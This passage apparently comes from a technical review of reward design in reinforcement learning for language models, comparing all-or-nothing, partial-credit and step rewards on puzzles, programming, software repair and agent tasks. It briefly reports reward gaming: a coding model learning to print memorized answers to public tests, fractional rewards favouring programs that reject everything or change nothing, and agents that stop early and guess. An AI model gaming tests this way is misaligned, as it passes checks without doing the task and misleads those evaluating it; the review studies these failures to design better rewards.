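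Rewarding agreement with the reference still trains models to follow a particular procedure, in which they explore every branch of the puzzle and leave the branch that leads to the answer until last. This is a reliable way to establish that an answer is missing, but it wastes steps when a short route exists. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, with the same range of chain lengths, so the study doesn't show whether models could abandon exhaustive search on problems better solved another way.

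For two of the three models, training on easier puzzles first made the reference solution unnecessary. They trained on puzzles with 5 dishes, then 15, and reached over 94% without it. But how easy the first puzzles needed to be depended on the model. When the first stage used 8 dishes, the 3-billion-parameter model learned nothing in either stage, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster than it had with 5.

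## Programs rewarded for each test they pass

Tests check what a program does, so a model can earn a reward for the fraction of tests its program passes without having to follow the steps of a reference solution. This reward therefore shows the effect of dense feedback alone. In one set of experiments, this partial credit helped a model learn to solve puzzles it had never solved before. On ordinary programming problems, it has usually worked no better than rewarding only programs that pass every test, unless the harder tests count for more.

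### Puzzles the model could not solve

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, for *RL Grokking Recipe*, partly to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it cannot do at all. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored symbols. One component removes the first symbol and routes the robot according to that symbol's color, and another adds a symbol to the end of the tape. They invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in its original training text.

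Each puzzle in the main experiment required a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue symbol followed by three reds). There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | The model never started learning |
| Fraction of tests passed | The reward rose for about 100 steps, then stalled with under 0.01% of programs complete |
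| Fraction of tests first, then all or nothing | After the switch, about 450 flat steps, then near-perfect success |

An exact progress reward could not have replaced the first stage, because it gives no average push in any direction when every attempt fails.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden improvement grokking, a term for abrupt learning after a long period without visible progress. They saw a similar jump with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and on other kinds of problems. In one of these runs, the model succeeded, but its performance collapsed when training continued.

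### Why partial credit stalled

A program can pass many tests without performing any part of the task. Suppose a puzzle requires finding the sequence BRRR and has ten test tapes. Five contain the sequence, one of them at the start, and five don't.

| Program | Tests passed | Fractional reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every tape | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
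| Finds BRRR anywhere but swaps "accept" and "reject" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds BRRR anywhere and accepts correctly | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The program that rejects everything earns half the reward without detecting any pattern. It is easy to write, because the language rejects a robot whenever the program doesn't specify where to send it. The third program needs only one correction to solve the problem, yet it earns nothing. A model trained on this reward would learn to avoid the third program and prefer the one that rejects everything.

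GRPO has little to learn from once most of the sampled programs earn about the same partial credit, just as when all of them score 0. The example is made up, and the real programs may have earned partial credit in other ways, but it shows how the reward can rise while the number of complete solutions hardly changes.

### Why the partial skill still helped

Partial credit can make complete solutions much more likely while leaving them too rare to notice. Suppose a correct program requires four independent choices, and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. It then writes a complete solution once in 160,000 attempts. If partial credit doubles each chance to 10%, the rate rises to one in 10,000. Each training step in the experiment sampled 768 programs, so a complete solution would appear about once every 13 steps instead of once every 208.

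The all-or-nothing reward can then reinforce these rare successes. In a group of 16 programs with one success, the successful program has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Groups without a success have no effect. Under the fractional reward, those groups would still push the model towards whichever incomplete programs passed the most tests, which could outweigh the effect of the few complete ones. This probably explains both the long flat period and the need to switch rewards.

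The change in the model's programs fits this account. Before training, the model answered the BRRR puzzle with a program that checked only the start of the tape. After training, its program kept scanning when a partial match failed. The tests did not specify this method, so the model had to find it by sampling.

Warming up with partial credit also helped on a family of puzzles that the model could already solve occasionally. After 100 steps with partial credit, the model learned faster and more steadily than one trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

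The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles, in which the factory must put a given sequence at the front of the tape. The fractional reward rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. These puzzles are difficult because components can add symbols only at the end. To put BR in front of a tape of red and blue symbols, a factory can add a yellow marker followed by BR, then move the original symbols from the front to the back one at a time until it reaches the marker. The obvious wrong program, which adds BR at the end, passes only when the tape is empty or contains only repeats of BR. The model can pass those tests without learning to move the original symbols, which may be why partial credit did not lead to the full method.

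### Which practice puzzles carry over

Sun and colleagues also tested whether practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, such as recognizing an exact tape. They then trained one copy on pattern-matching puzzles, such as building a factory that accepts one or more repetitions of BRB followed by any number of RR pairs. They trained another copy on numerical puzzles, such as accepting binary numbers of at least 27, where blue stands for 1 and red for 0. The two families were about equally hard for four language models.

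Both copies then trained on the original task of finding a sequence anywhere in the tape. The copy that had practiced pattern matching solved nearly all of these puzzles, while the copy that had practiced with numbers stalled at a low success rate.

Finding a sequence and matching a pattern both require a program to keep track of how much of a pattern it has seen, while comparing numbers requires tracking something else. So when a designer divides a hard task into practice tasks, those tasks have to teach parts of the method that the final task needs, not just become gradually harder. The designer must therefore already know something about that method. Partial credit from tests doesn't require this knowledge, but it can also fail to teach the necessary parts, as it did with the harder family.

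The comparison shows that a poor choice of practice tasks can limit learning even when the reward doesn't depend on how a program works. But it covers only one practice family of each type, so it doesn't establish how similar two tasks must be for skills to transfer.

### Transfer between bouncing-ball programs

In the sequence-finding experiment, the test puzzles were new but came from the same family, so the experiment did not test transfer to other kinds of problem. DELTA's transfer tests used a different task, writing a Python function that predicts the position of objects bouncing inside polygons. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 6,000 basic problems, 1,000 for each of six features such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. They then tested it on problems that had harder settings, combined skills or were intended to require new methods.

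| Change from the training problems | Share solved after training |
|---|---|
| None (new problems of the same type) | 70–85% |
| Harder settings, first level | 50–75% |
| Harder settings, second level | 15–50% |
| Harder settings, third level | Under 10% |
| Combined skills, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near 0% |

The harder settings had smaller containers with more sides and faster objects, which meant more collisions to calculate. After training, the model did surprisingly well on problems that combined skills, which it had almost never solved before. The OMEGA experiments found much weaker transfer of this kind in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a program can join two pieces of simulation code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to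 connect two methods.

The last row is harder to interpret. An accurate general simulator would, in principle, also predict periodic motion correctly, so the failures could come from numerical errors or unfamiliar geometry as well as from the lack of a new method.

These models trained only with the all-or-nothing reward, because the starting model could already solve some of the basic problems. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dense rewards help or harm transfer.

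### Why the DeepCoder team refused partial credit

*DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained without partial credit. Its developers expected that rewarding a program for passing K of N tests could teach the model to print the answers to public tests or to handle only simple edge cases. With 15 tests, a program that recognizes one input and prints a memorized answer would earn 1/15 under the fractional reward and nothing under an all-or-nothing one.

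Two other choices made shortcuts less likely to earn the reward. The team used only problems with at least five tests, because the model had learned to print memorized answers on problems with fewer. For problems with many tests, a program had to pass the 15 with the longest inputs, which the team considered the hardest. The all-or-nothing reward therefore also depended on well-chosen tests.

The finished model solved 60.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems sorted by date, compared with 53.0% for its starting model. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest also rose, from 69.7% to 73.8%, although its reinforcement learning used only programming problems. This is some evidence that skills learned from all-or-nothing rewards can transfer to another subject. Luo and colleagues did not report a model trained with partial credit, so their reasons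 for rejecting it are predictions.

### Partial credit on ordinary programming problems

Other teams did compare partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards, with mixed results. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench after 100 training steps with partial credit, compared with 59.2% with all-or-nothing rewards. In *Magistral* (2025), Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps. With partial credit, they discarded only a third as much data because of identical rewards, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. They suggest that partial credit may reinforce incorrect solutions and exaggerate minor differences between programs.

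The most thorough comparison comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models for 768 steps on problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, a programming practice site, and tested them on 403 held-out problems. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each program's reward with the average for the others in its group. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

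| Model and method | All or nothing, 1 attempt | Fraction of tests, 1 attempt | All or nothing, 16 attempts | Fraction of tests, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

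On single attempts, the two rewards gave nearly the same results for two of the models, and the all-or-nothing reward was better for the third. In the first GRPO run, partial credit led early in training but lost its lead later. This may help explain why *Klear-Reasoner* found an advantage for partial credit after only 100 steps, although that experiment also used a different model and training method.

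With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward led by about seven to nine problems in each of the four comparisons. The differences are small, and every comparison uses the same test problems. Still, a dense reward that checks no steps can apparently reduce the range of problems a model solves, relative to an outcome reward. If a step-rewarded model shows a similar loss, the cause may therefore be the partial credit and not the way the grader divides the task.

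Li and colleagues also tried the staged approach with the first model, using partial credit for 256 steps and then the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, almost exactly the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The result probably differs from DELTA's because this model could already solve many of the problems, so it had complete solutions to learn from at the start.

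### When more passed tests mean less progress

To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the sampled programs passed every test. They made a single small update with the fractional reward and found that, on average, it hardly changed the probability of a known correct program.

In one problem, the program must produce a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One sampled program multiplied all the numbers and divided by each one in turn. The product became so large that the program ran out of time on some inputs, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another program used a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a bug. The first program received the higher fractional reward, even though fixing the second would have been a shorter way to a full solution.

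To see how common this was, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with a correct one. It labeled programs helpful if they seemed fixable with small changes, and harmful if they used a different core algorithm, were too slow or relied on features of the tests. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, 116 had a harmful program that passed more tests than any helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems, training would have made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

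These figures may overstate the problem, because the comparison used only one correct program as a reference. A program with a different core algorithm would be labeled harmful even if it was an unfinished version of another valid method. This limitation doesn't affect the grid example, because the program that passed 84% of the tests was too slow to work.

### Giving harder tests more weight

Easy tests can dominate the fractional reward because there are so many of them. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined programs that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote before training. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one. Their method, VeRPO, gives a test less weight if many programs pass it, and also if many other tests have a similar pass rate, so a large group of easy tests can't outweigh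 a few hard ones.

They trained the model on contest problems, allowing up to four attempts at each and showing it the test results after every failed attempt. The table compares rewards on three sets of problems, including the hard part of BigCodeBench, where programs must use a variety of existing software libraries.

| Reward | BigCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
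| All or nothing | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Weighted tests | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Weighted tests plus all or nothing | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The ordinary fraction did worse than the all-or-nothing reward on two of the three sets, while the weighted tests did better on all three. Part of the last row's advantage comes from its all-or-nothing component, which gave a larger reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts. With that component alone, the Codeforces score was 34.7%, so the weighted tests added 5.7 points. The gains on BigCodeBench are smaller, but they suggest that a well-designed dense reward can also help on a different style of programming from the one used in training.

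Weighting matters even more when a model repairs existing software. Most tests for such a project already pass and only check that a change doesn't break anything, while a few new tests check the repair. If eight old tests pass and two new ones fail, doing nothing earns 0.8. A change that makes one new test pass but breaks two old ones earns 0.7, so the fractional reward favors doing nothing.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this bias in practice in *CodeLift*. When they used the fractional reward to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair software, its performance soon collapsed. Among changes that affected the tests, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times the average reward for progress. Attempts that left the share of passing tests unchanged received 58% of the positive advantages. The model was learning to avoid risky changes, much like a puzzle program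 that earns half the reward by rejecting everything.

CodeLift groups tests that exactly the same attempts pass, and counts attempts with identical test results as one. Each group's weight is proportional to the share of distinct attempts that fail it. If the two attempts in the example above are the only ones, the six tests that both pass get no weight. The two broken tests together get 0.25, the new test that one attempt passes gets 0.25, and the new test that neither passes gets 0.5. Both attempts then score 0.25, so doing nothing no longer has an advantage. As the model improves, the weights shift toward the tests it still fails.

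The full method also scores the software at points where the model ran its own tests, so useful early work earns credit even if a later change spoils it. Xu and colleagues tested the models on two collections of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified resembles the training tasks, which mostly involve changing one file. The problems in SWE-bench Pro are more complex and often require changes to several files.

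| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All or nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Weighted tests on the finished repair | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Weighted tests, with credit for intermediate states | 38.3% | 20.2% |

On the more complex problems, nearly all of the improvement over the all-or-nothing reward came from weighting the tests on the finished repair. Credit for intermediate states added 2.5 points on the familiar problems but only 0.3 on the more complex ones. Here a dense reward improved transfer to harder settings without prescribing how to divide the work. The benefit was smaller for a stronger starting model already specialized in programming, for which the full method beat the all-or-nothing reward on SWE-bench Pro by 1.0 to 1.7 points, depending on how training compared the attempts.

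## Agents rewarded for intermediate actions

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running a command or calling a tool, and read each result before choosing its next action. A step usually consists of some reasoning, one action and its result. A task can take dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which ones mattered, so step rewards should be especially useful for agents. In most of the comparisons below, agents with step rewards did better than agents rewarded only for outcomes, including on new categories of task. But most of these step rewards encouraged good working habits and did not prescribe a plan.

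### Why actions are hard to grade

A reader can check a line of algebra against the lines before it, but the value of an agent's action depends on what the agent learned from it and did next. Suppose someone asks an agent which of two museums is older. The agent looks up the first museum, finds that it opened in 1901, and answers that this one is older without looking up the second. A grader that checks only the actions the agent took will miss the mistake, because the search was sensible and the date is right.

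According to *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), current agents often stop too early and answer with a guess. In the museum example, the guess is right about half the time, and when it is, an outcome reward reinforces stopping early.

An action can also fail and still be useful. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that analyze data by writing and running code. One agent tried to read a column named "dataset" and learned from the error that the file had no such column, so it could then correct its code. Existing step graders often gave low scores to steps like this, even in attempts that reached the right answer.

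The same graders missed mistakes that caused no error message. Another agent said it had marked a 5.5-kilometer risk zone around proposed roads on a map. Its code ran without errors, but the zone did not appear.

To see how much these weaknesses mattered, Qiu and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each of the 450 data-analysis tasks in a collection called DABStep. Different graders then each chose one solution per task. One of them was the team's own grader, DataPRM, which has only 4 billion parameters.

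| Method of choosing | 4 solutions | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DataPRM-4B | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The large mathematics grader did worse than a majority vote, and its choices got worse when the number of solutions rose from 8 to 16. This step grader clearly failed to transfer to a new field.

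DataPRM was trained on about 7,000 labeled examples of data analysis. It can run its own code to check a step, and it gives a score of 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can still correct. A version without either feature reached 38.9% with 16 solutions, so these features account for only a small part of DataPRM's lead over the mathematics graders.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that steps and outcomes are less closely linked in agent tasks than in mathematics. Its method, TIPS, trains a grader to read a solution, reason about it, mark each step as valid or invalid, and predict whether the final result is right. The reward depends only on that prediction. If checking the steps helps the grader predict the result, training should also improve its step marks,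 as earlier results from DeepMind's outcome-trained grader suggested.

The mathematics test was ProcessBench, where a grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its score, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them. For agents, Fan and colleagues measured how accurately the grader located the first error in records of agents answering questions and using tools.

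| Starting model | Mathematics, before and after | Agent tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 |

The gains were 24.9 and 13.9 points in mathematics and 5.4 and 2.5 points on agent tasks, but these are different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues also divided each gain by the improvement in predicting outcomes, and the ratio was again larger in mathematics. They suggest that agents often fail because of missing actions, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, any of which can happen without an invalid step.

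They also prove a lower bound that shows why this matters. It concerns how much the grader's reasoning reveals about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

All quantities are in bits. U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the grader reasons about it. E depends on how often the grader's prediction is wrong. L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew which steps were valid.

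Suppose the outcome is initially a coin flip, so U is 1, and the grader is wrong 5% of the time, so E is about 0.29. In mathematics, someone who knows which steps are valid might misjudge the outcome only 2% of the time. L is then about 0.14, and the grader's reasoning must contain at least 0.57 bits of information about the steps. If the error rate is 20% in an agent task, L is about 0.72, and the reasoning is no longer guaranteed to contain any information about the steps. The grader can predict outcomes well without judging the steps, for example by noticing that the agent never looked up the second museum.

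The results for agents were also uneven. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, gained 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, but lost 3.2 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The training and test records came from the same four collections, so the gains are not evidence of transfer to new kinds of task.

### Rewards for planning, exploring and reflecting

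Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments that tested step-rewarded agents on new categories of task, in *RLVMR*. They argue that rewarding only success reinforces flawed or inefficient ways of reaching it. Their agent labels its reasoning as, for example, planning, exploring or reflecting. A program then applies fixed rules to reward actions that contribute to solving the task, and training combines these rewards with a reward for the final outcome.

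They tested the method in two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks such as putting a pencil on a desk or heating an object. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science tasks on subjects such as electricity and life cycles.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes three levels of difficulty for ALFWorld. The easiest level uses the training objects in new positions or quantities. The next uses unfamiliar object variants and instructions. At the hardest level, the agent trains on four of the six categories of household task and is tested on the other two. For example, an agent might practice heating and cleaning objects and then have to cool one.

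With RLVMR, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 83.6% of the tasks in the new household categories. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 89.1% at the easiest level, 87.9% at the next and 56.3% in the new categories. GiGPO also credits individual steps, but it derives that credit from outcomes by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. Its corresponding figures were 86.7%, 83.2% and 48.0%, so RLVMR's lead grew from 2.4 to 8.3 percentage points as the tasks became less familiar.

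*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists ScienceWorld results for GRPO with outcome rewards. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model size and method | Familiar tasks | New variants | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 21.1% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 25.8% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion, RLVMR | 46.9% | 34.3% | 26.5% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 49.1% | 30.1% | 26.6% |
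| 7 billion, GiGPO | 53.4% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| 7 billion, RLVMR | 67.2% | 43.0% | 32.2% |

RLVMR had the highest score in every column for both model sizes. With the larger model, its lead over GRPO shrank from 18.1 points on familiar tasks to 5.6 in new categories. Some shrinkage is expected because all the scores are lower in new categories. The larger GRPO model kept 54% of its score on familiar tasks, and the larger RLVMR model kept 48%. With the smaller models, GRPO kept 52% and RLVMR 57%. There is no consistent sign that the step rewards made skills transfer less well.

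This is good evidence that step rewards can help on new categories of task, but it is a weak test of the worry that they tie an agent to one way of decomposing a task. The rewards are for planning, exploring and reflecting, which can be part of any household or science task whatever its subgoals. ScienceWorld tasks have subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Rewarding those would be a more direct test, although repeatable bonuses could also change which behavior is best. The labels also complicate the result, since writing them may improve an agent's reasoning even without the extra rewards.

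The GiGPO results look more like the failure that critics of step rewards predict. In ScienceWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO on familiar tasks by 4.7 points with the smaller model and 4.3 with the larger, but trailed it in new categories by 6.2 and 0.8 points. One possible reason is that comparing actions from the same state teaches an agent what to do in the states it has practiced. GiGPO does not reward prescribed subgoals, so the loss cannot come from how a designer divided the task. GiGPO also did not always do worse on new tasks. On ALFWorld tasks with new variants, the smaller model scored 83.2% with GiGPO and 71.1% with GRPO.

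### Rewarding variety, or only completion

A step reward can also encourage an agent to try different approaches. In *DPEPO*, the agent works in up to four copies of the same simulation at once. Each step scores 2 if the agent doesn't repeat itself, and the score falls with each repeat. Training multiplies an attempt's advantage by the step score if the advantage is positive, and by 2 minus the score otherwise.

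Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and a failed one has an advantage of −1. A completely new action has a step score of 2, so it gets 2 × 1 = 2 in the successful attempt and 0 × −1 = 0 in the failed one. A repetitive action with a step score of 1.2 gets 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 in the successful attempt and 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 in the failed one. Training therefore does not discourage a completely new action when the attempt fails.

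The 7-billion-parameter DPEPO agent completed 66.6% of familiar ScienceWorld tasks, about the same as RLVMR. It completed 66.5% of new variants, compared with 43.0% for RLVMR, and 51.0% of tasks in new categories, compared with 32.2%. Much of this lead could have causes other than the step rewards. The agent had first imitated about 1,000 demonstrations, most written by a much larger model. It could also explore several copies of the simulation at once, and training counted an attempt as successful if any copy reached the goal. Still, the result shows that a step-rewarded agent can keep most of its ability when the category of task changes.

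Agents can also achieve strong results without step rewards. In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent rewarded only for completing the task reached completion rates of 97.78% in ALFWorld and 79.92% in ScienceWorld. Its performance dropped by only 3.66% in unseen environments. The training method was different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with RLVMR's. But they suggest that the GRPO scores in the table understate what outcome rewards can achieve, and that RLVMR's advantage might be smaller against a stronger baseline.

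### Step scores and variety in data analysis

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter programming model. Half of the reward came from the outcome and half from the average step score. If the grader's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, they replaced that score with the outcome.

Suppose an attempt has three good steps and then a wrong answer. Its average step score is 3/4, so its reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An attempt that begins with a correctable mistake and then succeeds in three good steps has an average of 3.5/4 and earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 ≈ 0.94. If the outcome is scored as 0 or 1, a failed attempt always earns less than 0.5 and a successful one earns more. An unusual approach that succeeds therefore always earns more than a conventional one that fails, which was not true of some rewards for matching a reference solution. Among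 successful attempts, the reward still favors steps the grader scores highly, and trial and error lowers the reward because a correctable mistake earns only half credit.

The trained model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two collections of questions about data. It did better on both than a model trained with outcome rewards alone. In describing the experiment, Qiu and colleagues do not name the problems used for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether either test set lies outside the training distribution. Neither test was designed to require a different way of dividing the work.

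Qiu and colleagues also tracked the variety of each model's output using entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. With outcome rewards alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The share of problems solved within three attempts also increased with step scores, but not with outcome rewards alone.

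In this experiment, the outcome reward narrowed the model more than the step reward did. Neither measure shows whether the model used different methods, and entropy also rises when a model only varies its wording.

The improvement may come from denser feedback, since training applied the combined reward to the whole attempt and did not credit steps individually. The model made four attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all four attempts succeed about two-thirds of the time. Their outcome rewards are then identical and provide no training signal for GRPO, but their step scores can still differ.

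### Checking actions with a solver

For some tasks, a program can judge an agent's actions more reliably than a learned grader can. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks each action with a program that can solve the game or puzzle. A solver that can evaluate any position can accept several good moves, not just the ones that match a single reference solution.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GRPO with outcome rewards in all three training environments. It also beat VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step by completing the attempt several times from that point. When training combined all three games with mathematics problems, the step-rewarded model had the highest average on general reasoning tests and the strongest results on agent tasks among the training setups compared.

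The step rewards therefore helped in training and did not prevent good performance on other tasks. But the method needs a reliable solver, and many of the tasks people want agents to do don't have one. The paper acknowledges that extending the method to less structured, open-ended tasks is difficult.

A program can also check the evidence an agent produces without being able to solve the task itself. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the checks for visual tasks include whether a cropped image comes from the right source and whether the final answer matches the agent's earlier claims. Adding verified step rewards to the outcome reward gave a 9-billion-parameter model better results than outcome-only GRPO on all five test sets.

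Checks like these let the agent choose its own plan, as long as its evidence is sound. But the visual checks did not directly test whether the agent had understood the image, so an agent could crop the correct region and still misread it.

### From fixed stages to free-form software repair

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, studies decomposition more directly. It trains a model on a fixed division of software repair, then lets the model organize the work itself. In the fixed workflow, the model first finds the files that need changing and then edits them. In a second role, it finds the relevant test files and writes a test that reproduces the bug.

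The designers used reinforcement learning only for the editing stage. A repair received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. A new test received a reward of 1 if it failed on the faulty software and passed once the correct repair was in place. The designers used the workflow to divide the task into parts and rewarded the outcome of each part, without grading the steps the model took to produce it.

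The resulting 72-billion-parameter model solved 48.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one repair and one test per problem, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and used the tests to choose among the repairs. Yang and colleagues then trained it to imitate 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software as a free-form agent. The agent's instructions suggest five stages, but it can return to earlier ones and decide when to finish. After this training, the model solved 48.6% of the problems with a single attempt at each.

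To find out which parts of the earlier training had helped, Yang and colleagues gave the same further training to four versions of the model:

- the original Qwen model
- the model after further training on about 150 billion tokens, mostly related to software development
- the model after it had also learned to imitate long reasoning about repairs
- the finished model, after reinforcement learning

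The finished model did best with nearly every amount of further training. After training on about 100 records, it matched the best single-attempt result that the original model reached with all 5,016. After training on all the records, the finished model kept solving more problems when allowed more than 70 turns, while the original model gained little beyond about 50.

Without further training, the finished model did worse as a free-form agent than the version before reinforcement learning, which fits the worry about decomposition. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have adapted too closely to the fixed workflow's input and output format. A small amount of further training removed this disadvantage. With 200 records, the version before reinforcement learning got markedly worse, while the finished model did not.

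The fixed-stage rewards contributed less than the comparison with the original Qwen model suggests. Once 200 records were available, the version given only the additional software training performed about as well as the later versions. Yang and colleagues also did not include a model trained on free-form repair with reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show whether training on fixed stages is better than training on the whole task.

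To see what the free-form agents had gained, they also checked each agent's work when it had first finished a repair but had not yet rerun the tests. Over three runs, the finished model had a correct repair at this point in 605 cases, compared with 484 for the original model. The agents' work after this point raised these totals by 113 and 94, respectively. The finished model therefore led by 140 cases overall, and it already led by 121 after the first repair.

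Most of the gain therefore came from doing a familiar part of the job better, and much less came from revising the work afterwards. The agents could also learn from Claude's records how to organize free-form repair. The experiment shows that skills practiced within fixed stages can remain useful when the stages are no longer fixed, but it doesn't show that the model learned from those stages how to divide up an unfamiliar task.
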